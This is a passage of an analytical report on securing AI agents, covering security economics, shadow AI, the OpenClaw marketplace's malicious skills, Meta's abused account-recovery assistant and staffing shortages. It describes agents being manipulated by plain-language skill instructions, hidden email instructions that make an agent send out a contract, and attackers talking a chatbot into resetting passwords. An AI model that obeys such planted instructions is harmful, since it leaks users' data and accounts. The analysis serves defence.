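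Attackers also have fewer procedures to follow. Sophos cites an AI-assisted campaign that compromised more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks, a shorter period than the median time Verizon reports for fixing a single flaw. In August 2026, over 100 technology companies warned in an open letter that AI-enabled attacks would become widespread within months, according to the OECD's *Tech Giants Warn of Surge in AI-Driven Cyberattacks, Urge Global Cyber Defense*. Many of the signatories sell AI, security products or both, so the letter is better evidence of industry concern than of the number of attacks.

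Those who expect AI to favour defence can reply that developers can search their source code for flaws before release, and that one repair protects every customer who installs it. The share of newly published flaws that attackers exploit has so far held steady at about 1.4%, according to VulnCheck figures cited by Cornelißen.

If the number of published flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. At that pace, the annual number would rise by about 67%. Zero Day Clock's total for the same months implies a rise of about 80% in published flaws, so exploitation has been growing only slightly more slowly than disclosure. Some of the flaws published in the summer will also have been exploited for the first time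 since the count was made.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI favours attackers when a flaw is already public, but gives defenders the advantage when they can remove the flaw before release. Most organisations face the first situation because they run software that others wrote. AI has made finding and exploiting flaws much faster, but has done little to speed up the slow work of installing patches on every machine.

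Automatic patching could change this, and Abbasi argues for software that confirms a flaw and repairs it without waiting for a person. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI repair may suit laboratories and test environments, but not yet production systems. A faulty patch there can shut down the service it was meant to protect, which is why many organisations have approval steps and maintenance windows.

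## Pressure to deploy agents before they are secured

Limits on an agent's permissions can reduce the damage from undiscovered flaws, but someone has to build and test those limits before release, and the people who choose the release date often have reasons not to wait.

Suppose a new AI customer-service agent would save a company $50,000 a month. The manager responsible for it sees the saving as soon as the agent starts work, and every month of security review delays that. The loss the review might prevent is uncertain, and part of it may fall on others, such as customers whose data leaks or a security team with a separate budget. If each such agent has a 20% chance of causing a serious breach in its first year, about four in five managers who skip the review will see no serious breach that year, and their decision will look sensible. Competition adds to the pressure if customers can move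 to a rival that has already released its agent.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb modelled how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. The firm chooses its spending, z, to maximise:

expected net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

Here v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra, and S(z, v) is that probability after the firm spends z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack comes. The first part of the formula is the expected loss that the spending prevents. The firm should stop spending when another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

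If an attack on the customer-service agent is certain in the first year of use and has a 20% chance of succeeding and costing the firm $2 million, the expected loss is $400,000. The example also uses S = v ÷ (1 + z ÷ $100,000), which belongs to one of the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb studied.

| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
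|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| $50,000 | 13.3% | $267,000 | $317,000 |
| $100,000 | 10% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $200,000 | 6.7% | $133,000 | $333,000 |

The firm does best by spending $100,000, which is 25% of the original expected loss. A second $100,000 would prevent only about $67,000 of loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that for both families of functions, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. This is a ceiling, not a recommended budget, and it depends on the shape of S. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that other functions meeting the model's general conditions can justify spending up to 50%.

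The manager's incentives can also reduce spending in this example. If customers bear half of the $2 million loss, the best amount for the firm to spend falls to about $41,000. If they bear three-quarters, it falls to zero, although the total expected loss is still $400,000. A firm that bears the whole loss but thinks the chance of a breach is 5% instead of 20% would also spend nothing.

Delay has a similar effect. If $100,000 of security work holds up the release by two months, the firm also gives up $100,000 in savings. The total cost equals the $200,000 of expected loss that the work prevents, so the firm only breaks even. With a third month of delay, it would lose money on the full review even if it bore the full cost of a breach.

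### Where the model fails for agents

The model assumes that the firm knows v and L. Hardly any firm knows them for agents, because incident rates are unavailable and an agent's abilities change with each new AI model or tool.

In the model, security spending lowers the chance of a successful attack but not the size of the loss, L. Some of the best protections for agents, such as narrower permissions, mainly reduce the loss. L also isn't fixed, since it grows whenever someone connects the agent to another system.

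Gordon and Loeb also assume that each dollar buys slightly less protection than the last, and that enough spending brings the risk as close to zero as the firm likes. But filters against prompt injection leave some risk however much the firm spends on them, and removing one unnecessary permission may eliminate a large risk at almost no cost. There may therefore be no smooth curve from which to work out the best amount to spend.

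The firm in the model decides only once how much to spend on security, and no attacker adapts to its choice. It also treats a certain loss of $1 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million as equivalent, which is unrealistic if the larger loss would bankrupt it. The 37% ceiling is therefore a poor guide to how much to spend on securing an agent. The model is more useful for showing why a firm may spend too little even when its managers calculate correctly.

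### Stated concern and actual conduct

Technical staff say they care about controlling AI, but many lack the means. Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, surveyed 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports that 85% considered visibility into AI's false outputs important, while 58% said their organisation could monitor for them effectively.

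Overconfidence may matter as much as pressure. *Agents have hit the mainstream in software engineering* (Kelly, 2026) reports findings from Harness, which sells tools for building and releasing software, that 87% of engineering teams had an "agent-related security event" in the past year. Three-quarters of respondents were confident that their agents were secure end to end, yet 88% of this group had experienced an event. These figures imply a share of about 84% among the rest, so the confident respondents were no less likely to have had one. While 77% were confident that they had a complete inventory of their agents, models and tool connections, only 44% could verify it.

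A manager who wrongly believes that an agent is secure sees no conflict between speed and safety. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the firm that estimates a 5% risk when the true risk is 20% makes this kind of mistake. Telling such a manager to resist commercial pressure would achieve little, but demonstrating a successful test attack on the agent might change the decision.

None of these answers shows that a deadline caused a missing control. The demand for faster authorisation in the survey of 3,600 business decision-makers comes closer to showing this, but just as many respondents wanted better control of AI, so they were not simply asking for less scrutiny.

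Counts of agent releases that skipped a security review are hard to find. The closest figure comes from Illumio's survey, in which 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. This is better evidence than a statement of concern because respondents were admitting to something they had done, but the figure is not specific to security reviews.

### Shadow AI

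Employees can bypass a review by using AI tools without approval. They face the same incentives as the manager, on a smaller scale. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot saves an hour, while the company bears most of the loss if the contract leaks. With an agent, the employee may also hand over a password or connect a company account, and the tool can keep using that access after the employee has forgotten about it.

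Shadow AI is evidence of what people do, but security teams can count only what they discover. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 82% of organisations had found previously unknown agents. The share that have such agents may be higher, because an organisation that never searched could truthfully report finding none.

In IBM's 2025 study of 600 breached organisations, one in five reported a breach due to shadow AI, meaning AI tools used without the organisation's approval. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Shadow AI didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, because companies that overlook unapproved tools may also be slower to notice intruders.

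Stricter review can make the problem worse if employees bypass it. If approval for a tool takes three months, some people will install it without approval, because installing it takes only a few minutes. A security team can make this less likely by approving low-risk uses quickly and reserving the long review for agents that can spend money, delete data or read confidential files.

### OpenClaw and its malicious add-ons

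OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on a user's computer, where it can execute commands, read files and control a browser. According to the security vendor Securonix, it also connects to services such as Slack, Teams and WhatsApp, so an employee who installs it without permission can give it access to company conversations. Users extend the agent with "skills", add-ons that others publish on a marketplace called ClawHub.

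To publish a skill on the marketplace, a publisher needed only a file describing it and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). AI Era's *ClawHavoc*, a less authoritative web page, adds that nobody verified skills before publication. The table takes the dates of the warning and the main repairs from *ClawHavoc*, and its other dates from Securonix, *Towards Secure Agent Skills* and the security company Secure Blink.

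| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The agent launches under the name Clawdbot |
| January 2026 | A research note describes the marketplace's weaknesses in theory |
| 27 January | The first known malicious skills appear |
| 1 February | The security company Koi Security discloses a coordinated campaign |
| 2 February | OpenClaw has more than 145,000 stars on GitHub |
| 2–3 February | OpenClaw's creator adds a way for users to report skills |
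| 5 February | Researchers have identified at least 1,184 malicious skills |
| 7 February | OpenClaw arranges scanning by VirusTotal, a malware-checking service |
| 12 February | OpenClaw releases repairs for more than 40 vulnerabilities |
| 16 February | OpenClaw has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub |

On 4 February, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) warned of OpenClaw skills that posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading systems, and used convincing documentation to trick users into installing malware. The malware collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to users' AI accounts.

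Estimates of the campaign's size rose quickly. ThaiCERT put the number of malicious skills at more than 230. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Koi found 341, of which 335 appeared to belong to one campaign. *ASTELD* (2026) compares Koi's result with a later scan by the security company Bitdefender, which found at least 824. The marketplace grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 between the two scans, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8% even though the number of malicious skills more than doubled. The scans used different methods, which may explain part of either change.

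These are counts of add-ons, not victims. Download figures can't be used to estimate the number of victims because the attackers inflated them to push their add-ons up the rankings. Atherton recorded the whole campaign as one incident in the AI Incident Database.

OpenClaw's popularity kept growing after the disclosure. Its GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, rose by more than a third in two weeks. There is no sign that the warning put people off, although stars don't measure installations and some of the new interest may have come from the news itself.

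The repair was quick by ordinary standards. Scanning began 11 days after the first known malicious upload and six days after Koi's disclosure. But removing a malicious skill does not recover a stolen password, so victims still had to replace every credential that the skill could have read. Checks at publication would have slowed the marketplace's rapid growth, which benefited its operators, while users bore most of the loss from the malicious skills.

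Scanning also has limits. *ASTELD* argues that tools designed to examine code are fundamentally insufficient, because a malicious skill can consist entirely of plain-language instructions to the agent. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites an analysis of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub using three scanners. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged as malicious, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% by all three. A marketplace relying on a single scanner would therefore get a very different list depending on which one it chose, though some of the disagreement may come from false alarms rather than missed malware.

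### Meta's support assistant

Meta had a practical reason to automate account recovery. Instagram users who lost their accounts could wait weeks for help, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026). Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that success in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada that year. The company later credited its automated support agents with the improvement.

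On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced the wide release of an AI support assistant that could reset passwords on Facebook and would later take actions on Instagram. It typically responded in under five seconds. Help for people locked out of their accounts began with selected cases in the US and Canada. Meta also described early tests in which another AI system prevented an account takeover by detecting a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

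Attackers began taking over Instagram accounts through the recovery assistant on 17 April, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Meta discovered the problem 44 days later, on 31 May, when word of the method was spreading on the messaging service Telegram. The public warning may have come earlier. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) dates the hackers' discovery of the flaw to March in a photo caption but to May in the text, which cannot be right because the attacks began in April.

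Meta disabled the recovery assistant on the day of discovery and cancelled the password-reset links it had issued, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. On 1 June a spokesman said the company had fixed the issue. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, more users reported losing access the next day, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. These reports don't prove that the repair failed, because attackers may have taken some of the accounts earlier, and Meta had also required owners of affected accounts to pass a security check before logging in.

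The company reported 20,225 affected people to Maine. In the Nebraska letter, it called its count for that state an upper bound because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' owners. According to internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, about 34,000 accounts were affected, of which 20,000 were breached and more than 3,500 lost their user names. The affected accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and that of a senior US Space Force official.

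Meta said the AI tool worked as intended, but a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether a reset link was going to the account owner's registered address. Experts who spoke to Reuters said attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without independently verifying identity. Both explanations can be true, since the missing check was an ordinary software flaw that strangers could exploit quickly and repeatedly through the assistant. The case counts as an AI security incident because the attackers worked through an AI system with the power to reset passwords.

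Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the accounts that used it from takeover. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could request password resets even for these accounts, but Meta explained in its letter that they could not log in with a new password alone. A safeguard outside the AI therefore limited the damage when the recovery process failed.

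Meta's decisions after the breach show its priorities better than its public statements do. The internal documents record an agreement "to leave all products on and to pause one ongoing experiment"; the experiment was a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords. In early June, the company launched an AI agent that other businesses can use for customer service. In letters to state officials, Meta promised to repair the faulty check before relaunching the recovery tool and to review similar processes across its platforms.

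A company under pressure to show results from AI might choose this course, but so might one that had correctly traced the problem to a single bug. There is no public evidence that the assistant was released without a security review, or that a longer review would have found the flaw. Checking that the system rejected an unregistered address, a basic test for any account-recovery system, would have exposed it. The 44 days before discovery are harder to excuse, because by then the failure was in monitoring rather than the release schedule.

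### Firms that hold back, and the cost of waiting

Many organisations do wait to deploy agents fully. In the AI Index and McKinsey survey, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to fully scaled use of agents, according to Stanford HAI. The next most common answers were technical limitations and regulatory uncertainty, at 38% each. Only 9% cited a lack of executive support.

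The 62% is the share of respondents who named security as an obstacle, though it is often read as the share for which security is the main one. The answers add up to 303%, so respondents chose about three each on average. The question was also about full-scale use, so a company could have agents working in several departments and still name security as a reason for not expanding further. The figure is therefore good evidence that security concerns affect decisions about scaling, but weaker evidence that companies secure their first agents before releasing them.

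Precautions may also delay releases less than managers fear. In the same survey, 16% of respondents said responsible AI policies had slowed their time to market, while 19% said the policies had sped it up. Both shares were higher than in 2024. Clear rules can save time if teams no longer have to negotiate each release from scratch. However, these are opinions about policies in general, and testing an agent's security thoroughly could take much longer than complying with a policy on fairness or documentation.

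Waiting to deploy an agent can reduce security. If a company postponed a sound tool for recovering hacked accounts by six months, more accounts would remain under criminals' control. Delaying agents that help defenders can also do harm. In Splunk's survey, 86% of respondents said AI had sped up their detection of IT or security problems, and 36% called the improvement significant. The other 14% said agents had made problems harder to detect and resolve, partly because staff had to double-check the agents' answers. Splunk sells monitoring products, and the survey recorded respondents' impressions rather than measured detection times, but the possible benefit should count in any decision to delay deployment.

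Defenders also learn things from early use that a laboratory test would miss. Attackers on ClawHub combined fake popularity, imitation product names and plain-language instructions in a way that few testers would have predicted. After Koi published its findings, other researchers took only four days to trace more than a thousand malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts. Future marketplaces can use what these researchers learned.

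Much of that knowledge came from harm to users who lost passwords. Companies could learn some of the same lessons with far less harm from a pilot with a few hundred informed volunteers, test accounts and narrow permissions, although it would attract fewer attackers. The pilot would also need close monitoring. Meta began its login help with selected cases in two countries, but takeovers still went undetected for six weeks.

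## Shortages of skills, money and clear responsibility

An organisation willing to wait for a security review still needs people who can do one, money to pay them, and someone with the authority to act on their findings. Surveys report shortages of all three but often don't distinguish between them, even though more money won't help a company where nobody has the authority to switch off an AI agent.

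### The skills needed to secure an agent

Securing an agent requires application security, identity management and knowledge of how language models fail. Application security means finding and removing flaws in software, such as a tool that passes an agent's text to a database unchecked. Identity management covers which account an agent uses, what that account can access and how quickly someone can revoke it. Language model failures include inconsistent responses to injected instructions.

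Few people have all three skills because each usually belongs to a different job, and agents are too new for many people to have years of experience with them. If one in five security specialists had each skill, and having one didn't make a person more likely to have another, only one in 125 would have all three. A large company can make up for this by assigning three specialists to the same agent, which a company with one security employee can't do.

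*Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) is the largest recent survey of the profession. ISC2, a non-profit that certifies security staff, surveyed 16,029 people for it in July and August 2025. AI was the skill their teams most often needed, at 41%, ahead of cloud security at 36% and application security at 28%.

"AI skills" can mean using AI for defence or securing AI systems. Among respondents who focused on AI skills, 42% considered using AI to detect and respond to threats a key skill, while 35% chose defending AI models from attack. In their own studies, 48% of respondents were building general AI knowledge, but only 22% were learning to audit the security and integrity of AI systems.

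Job advertisements have the same ambiguity. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) reports that 28.5% of cybersecurity job postings in the G7 countries asked for AI skills, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The figures come from the AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group. Senior roles grew by 65% and junior ones by only 5.9%, which could prolong the shortage by leaving fewer juniors to become experienced staff. In a related Cisco survey, 49% of employers struggled to find juniors with hands-on experience of AI agents, and 48% struggled to find technical depth in cybersecurity.

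Employers and professional bodies are still working out what AI security jobs should be. Poireault (2026) reports in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* that ISC2 set up a coalition in October 2026 to map careers in the field.

### Obstacles in the AI Index and McKinsey survey

The AI Index and McKinsey survey asked organisations about the main obstacles to putting responsible AI measures in place. Stanford HAI gives these figures:

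| Obstacle | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and training gaps | 51% | 59% |
| Resource or budget constraints | 45% | 48% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Organisational resistance | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |

Knowledge gaps were the most cited obstacle in both years, but roughly half of the eight-point rise came from respondents naming more obstacles in 2025, about 2.3 each compared with 2.1. If knowledge gaps had kept the same share of all answers, the proportion of respondents citing them would still have risen to about 55%. The change in the sample may explain some of the remaining increase.

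The question also covered responsible AI as a whole, so a company that doesn't understand the EU's documentation rules has a knowledge gap even if its engineers know how to restrict an agent.

A separate question about obstacles to using agents at full scale is more relevant to security. Budget constraints ranked lower on that question, at 34%, slightly behind gaps in the tools and controls for responsible AI, at 36%, and 28% named immature suppliers. The published answers don't include knowledge gaps, so they don't show whether a lack of skills limits the use of agents more than a lack of money.

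### Missing skills, unfilled posts and frozen budgets

A team can lack expertise even when every post is filled. It can also have money for a post but find nobody suitable, or find a good candidate during a hiring freeze. In an ISACA survey, 62% of respondents said their organisation would hire for roles such as audit, risk and cybersecurity in the coming year. Of these, 44%, or about 27% of all respondents, expected difficulty finding qualified candidates.

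| Shortage | Evidence | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing skills | 59% report critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% (ISC2) | Training, specialist contractors |
| Unfilled posts | About 27% plan to hire and expect difficulty (ISACA) | Better pay, wider recruitment, training juniors |
| Frozen budgets | 36% had security budget cuts, and 33% lack the money to staff teams adequately (ISC2) | More money, or controls that need fewer staff |

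More respondents to ISC2's study reported serious skills needs, but the share who said their team had the right number of people also rose, from 30% to 34%. ISC2 stopped publishing its estimate of how many more workers the profession needs, because respondents now consider skills the more pressing problem.

SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. In its survey of about 1,000 people, 60% said their teams lacked the right skills, and 27% of organisations reported breaches tied to gaps in capability. Both bodies stand to gain from this diagnosis, since SANS sells training and ISC2 issues professional certifications.

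Only 11% of the 587 security chiefs in a 2025 survey said they had enough staff, according to Security Boulevard's *Survey Sees Drop in Cybersecurity Spending Growth Rates*. The research company IANS ran the survey with Artico Search, an executive recruiter with a reason to emphasise hiring. Security chiefs may also set a higher standard for "enough" than the wider group that ISC2 surveyed.

Official figures on AI security skills are harder to find. NIST featured ISC2's research in its workforce webinar, *Shaping the Future of the Cyber Workforce in the Age of AI* (2026), so a government source can rely on the same survey.

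### Where new security money goes

Estimates of budget growth vary. IANS (2025) put average growth at 4% in 2025, down from 8% in 2024 and the lowest in five years. The consultancy BCG, which surveyed about 300 security leaders, put growth in 2025 at 12%. ISG's *2026 Cybersecurity Study* (2026) found an average increase of 5% for 2026. The samples differ, and none of the figures measures what the money bought. BCG notes that established suppliers are charging more for AI features, and if prices rise by 5%, a budget that grows by 4% buys about 1% less.

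BCG's respondents also have to budget for securing models, agents and AI-written code on top of ordinary networks and data. In ISG's survey, 58% of respondents said their budgets were insufficient for AI-related risks.

AI attracts much of the new money. In a later IANS survey of more than 500 executives, 69% of security chiefs made "AI for security" their main priority for new spending (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI tops cybersecurity spending as CISOs boost budgets*), although overall funding was flat (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). But "AI for security" means tools that help defenders, and a company can buy such tools without restricting any of its own AI agents.

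Many companies appear not to have paid for protecting their agents yet. In BCG's survey, only 23% of respondents monitored or logged agents, and fewer than 20% had adopted prompt-injection detection or governance of the accounts that software uses. Companies with more of these controls were much less likely to report significant harm from exploited AI flaws or leaks to AI tools. These companies may also have better staff and larger budgets, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

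### Workload

Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 1,500 security professionals. Of these, 87% said AI was significantly increasing their security operations team's workload, and 47% felt overwhelmed at work. ISC2 also found that 47% of its respondents often felt overwhelmed by their workload, which makes Darktrace's figure more credible, although neither survey measured hours worked or cases handled.

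It is unclear whether the 87% figure measures workload. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the page that offers the full results, reports that 87% of respondents say AI is increasing the number of threats that need attention. If both descriptions of the figure come from one question, the survey didn't measure workload directly. The page also advertises Darktrace's AI security platform, and the survey's findings give readers a reason to buy one.

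The share of respondents who considered their organisation inadequately prepared for AI-powered attacks fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025, and was 46% in 2026. The one-point rise could easily be chance, so readiness appears to have stalled, at least in the opinion of the people responsible for it. Differences between countries were much larger, with 77% feeling unprepared in Japan and 21% in Brazil, though part of that gap could reflect attitudes to admitting weakness.

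In Darktrace's survey, insufficient budget ranked near the bottom of the obstacles that respondents named, and "insufficient knowledge or use of AI-driven countermeasures" ranked near the top. The second answer covers both teams that need training in AI defences and teams that might need money to buy them from vendors such as Darktrace. The low ranking of budget is therefore weak evidence that money is no longer a constraint.

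### Who owns AI governance

The AI Index and McKinsey survey also asked which part of the business had primary responsibility for AI governance.

| Primary owner | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | 21% | 21% |
| Risk and compliance | 13% | 19% |
| Dedicated AI governance roles | 14% | 17% |
| Data and analytics | 17% | 13% |
| Engineering | 10% | 8% |
| Legal | 7% | 6% |
| Internal audit or ethics | 4% | 5% |
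| Nobody | 9% | 5% |

In the chart underlying Stanford HAI's summary, the share of organisations that gave dedicated AI governance roles primary responsibility rose from 14% to 17% in 2025. The summary misleadingly gives 17% as the growth in these roles, and Zweifel-Keegan's *Can AI governance catch up to innovation?* repeats the claim. The survey didn't count how many people held these jobs.

Only 5% of organisations had no owner for AI governance, but that owner isn't necessarily responsible for each AI agent. In one Cloud Security Alliance survey, few organisations had a defined owner for more than three-quarters of their agents. A compliance department, for example, can run the company's AI policy without the technical access to disable an agent.

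Dividing responsibility among departments slows action mainly because requests wait for attention. Suppose security, legal, risk and IT must approve a change to an agent's permissions one after another. If each takes three working days to reach the request and an hour to consider it, approval takes more than 12 working days, of which only four hours are work. Doubling one department's staff would shorten only that department's part of the delay.

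Security staff also depend on colleagues whose priorities differ from theirs. In a study by the professional association ISSA, most security professionals found their colleagues' involvement in security a challenge (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *Over Two-Thirds of Security Pros Say Cyber Is Getting Harder*).

### An agent that nobody monitors

Suppose a sales department buys an agent that answers customers' emails. The IT department connects it to the shared mailbox and gives it an account that can read every company contract, because the request didn't specify folders. The agent's logs go to the supplier's website, where only sales managers can open them. The security team monitors employees' accounts and doesn't know the agent exists.

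| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hidden instructions in an email make the agent send a customer's contract to an outsider |
| 3 | A salesperson notices the message and reports it to the supplier as a fault |
| 8 | The supplier replies that the agent stayed within the permissions IT had set |
| 9 | Sales asks IT to narrow the permissions, and IT asks for the approval of the agent's owner, but no record names one |
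| 14 | The request reaches the security team, which disables the account within an hour |

Each department followed its own procedures, but an hour's work took two weeks to start. If the contract contained personal data and the GDPR's 72-hour reporting period began when the salesperson noticed the message, the deadline passed eight days before the security team heard about the message.

An owner with the authority to disable the account could have done so on day 3, and the security team might have detected the problem sooner if it had been sent the logs. IT could also refuse to connect any agent until the request names an owner and the folders the agent needs. These changes take some effort, but they don't require a new department or a scarce specialist.

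Putting one department in charge of every decision also has drawbacks. A small security team that handles every request becomes a bottleneck, which encourages shadow AI. Separate departments also check one another, which is useful when the manager who wants an agent has a reason to release it early. A company can keep those checks before release and still give one person the power to stop the agent afterwards.

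IANS (2026) similarly found that security chiefs' confidence in AI comes from organisational readiness rather than from having more controls. However, many organisations trust their agents' permissions without enforcing least privilege, so confidence is a poor measure of security.

### Large and small organisations

Small organisations often can't afford a specialist. *2026 CISO Salary Report* (Townsend, 2026) puts the median total pay of a US security chief at $397,000. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending averaged 0.75% of revenue in a benchmark of retail and hospitality companies. At that rate, a company with revenue of $10 billion would have $75 million for security, while one with $50 million would have $375,000, which is less than the security chief's median pay.

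The small company's budget could be even lower. In the same benchmark, IT spending averages 3.9% of revenue and security averages 5.8% of the IT budget. Together these imply security spending of 0.23% of revenue, or about $113,000 for the small company. However, the two averages may come from different groups of respondents. They also describe mostly large organisations, and small ones may spend a larger share of revenue because some costs are fixed.

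Planned spending on responsible AI also rises with revenue. According to Stanford HAI, 80% of organisations with revenue below $1 billion expected to invest less than $5 million, compared with 18% of those with revenue of at least $30 billion. Among the largest group, 41% expected to invest $25 million or more. A smaller company can spend a larger share of its revenue and still be able to hire far fewer people. For example, a company with revenue of $500 million that invests $1 million spends 0.2% of its revenue, while a $30 billion company that invests $25 million spends 0.08%.

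Security hiring freezes and layoffs are more common at large organisations than at small ones. ISC2 found hiring freezes at 49% of organisations with at least 10,000 employees and 28% of those with fewer than 100, and layoffs at 32% and 17% respectively. The study's overall figure for hiring freezes is 39% in one passage and 34% in another. The lower number may be an error, because 34% is also the figure for promotion freezes. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), based on 355 security chiefs at companies with revenue above $1 billion, describes a role that keeps expanding while budgets grow more slowly.

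In ISC2's data, 70% of respondents at small organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security event, compared with 52% at the largest organisations. This may not mean that small organisations suffer more attacks, because ISC2 asked respondents about their own experience. Someone who handles all of a small company's security sees every event, while an analyst at a bank may see only one type. The events also included AI-written phishing, so the figures don't measure attacks on AI agents.

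### Would more staff close the gap?

Recent security hiring has been far too slow to keep up with the growth in agents. Security staff grew by an average of 7% in 2025, and only 45% of organisations added any, down from 67% in 2022, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Teams Hit by Lowest Budget Growth in Five Years*. Salesforce's customers increased their number of agents by about 7% a month, which multiplies the number by 2.25 over a year. If both rates applied to the same company, each security employee would be responsible for about 2.1 times as many agents after a year (2.25 ÷ 1.07).

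A ten-person team would have to recruit 12 or 13 more people within the year to keep the number of agents per person constant by hiring alone. The comparison is rough because agents don't all need the same attention, and a tenth copy of a well-tested agent should take less work than the first. Even so, the gap is too large for ordinary recruitment to close.

Training existing staff avoids the need to recruit but takes time from their other work. If each member of a ten-person team needs 200 hours of study and can spare four hours a week, the training takes 50 weeks and uses the equivalent of one full-time employee's hours. The number of agents could double before everyone finishes. In ISC2's study, only 28% of respondents said their organisation allowed time for professional development during working hours, and a quarter said skills shortages had left them without the time or resources to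 train staff. Training one or two people first, and making them responsible for the agents with the widest permissions, would produce results sooner.

More staff would still help with some tasks. An organisation needs someone on duty at night who can disable an agent, and people who approve an agent's payments need time to check them. In ISC2's survey, 72% of respondents agreed that cutting security staff significantly increases the risk of a breach, though they were judging the value of their own jobs.

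Automation could let each person handle more agents. Suppose a permissions review takes four hours, and AI reduces the manual work to one hour but adds an hour of checking. The team can then do twice as many reviews in the same time, which is almost enough to keep up with a year's growth in agents at the Salesforce rate. If checking takes three hours, each review still takes four hours and the team saves no time.

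ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI, and 63% said they had spent more time reviewing its outputs over the past year. Most (89%) also said AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes at their organisations. One bad recommendation would be enough for a yes, so this isn't an error rate. AI's net effect may still be positive. In ISC2's 2025 study, 63% of teams using AI security tools reported a significant boost to productivity, and in the 2026 survey, 48% of respondents said AI had reduced their stress, while 32% said it had increased it.

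Automation can also leave responsibility unclear. When an AI recommendation turns out to be wrong, half of the 856 respondents said their organisation holds the human decision-maker accountable, but 10% described accountability as ambiguous and 8% said there was no clear owner. A reviewer who will be blamed for mistakes has good reason to recheck everything, which reduces the time automation saves.

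Suppliers can save their customers a lot of work by making one repair that protects them all. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak required no action from the organisations using Copilot. Suppose a safer way of storing agents' credentials would take each of 5,000 customers 20 hours to build. Together they would spend 100,000 hours, or about 50 person-years. If the supplier spent ten person-years building it into the product instead, it would save four-fifths of that work. Customers without security staff would also get the same protection as a bank.

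Suppliers don't always have a reason to make strict settings the default. Those settings make an agent harder to set up, and a customer comparing two products may choose the one that works immediately. Buyers could change that incentive by asking, before they sign a contract, for restricted permissions, usable logs and a way to disable the agent.

A supplier can set a new agent to start with no file access, but it can't know which contracts a particular sales team needs. The customer still has to choose which files the agent can open and name the person who may switch it off. A small company with three agents could do both in an afternoon.

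## Comparing incident growth with the growth of defence

Recorded AI incidents rose by 55% in 2025, while organisations' average maturity in responsible AI rose from 2.0 to 2.3 on a four-point scale. Stanford HAI published both figures in the same chapter, which concludes that responsible AI is not keeping pace with deployment. The figures do not establish that incidents grew by 55% and defences by 15%.

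The 15% rise in McKinsey's maturity score is meaningless as a percentage, because the numbers on the scale are labels for levels, not quantities. If McKinsey had numbered the levels from 0 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the same answers would have produced a rise from 1.0 to 1.3, or 30%. The score also doesn't measure how many incidents an organisation can prevent or resolve in a month, and a fair comparison needs incidents and defence to be measured in the same unit.

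### Incidents per month

One way to compare incidents with defence is to count how many incidents need a response each month and how many the security team can handle in that time. An incident needs a response if someone has to investigate it, contain it or repair the damage.

Suppose a large company's team receives 100 AI security incidents a month and can handle 120. Its workload grows by 55% a year and its capacity by 15%. These rates borrow the published figures only for illustration, since a database compiled from news stories doesn't measure any company's workload. The two sides become equal after t years, when:

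100 × 1.55^t = 120 × 1.15^t

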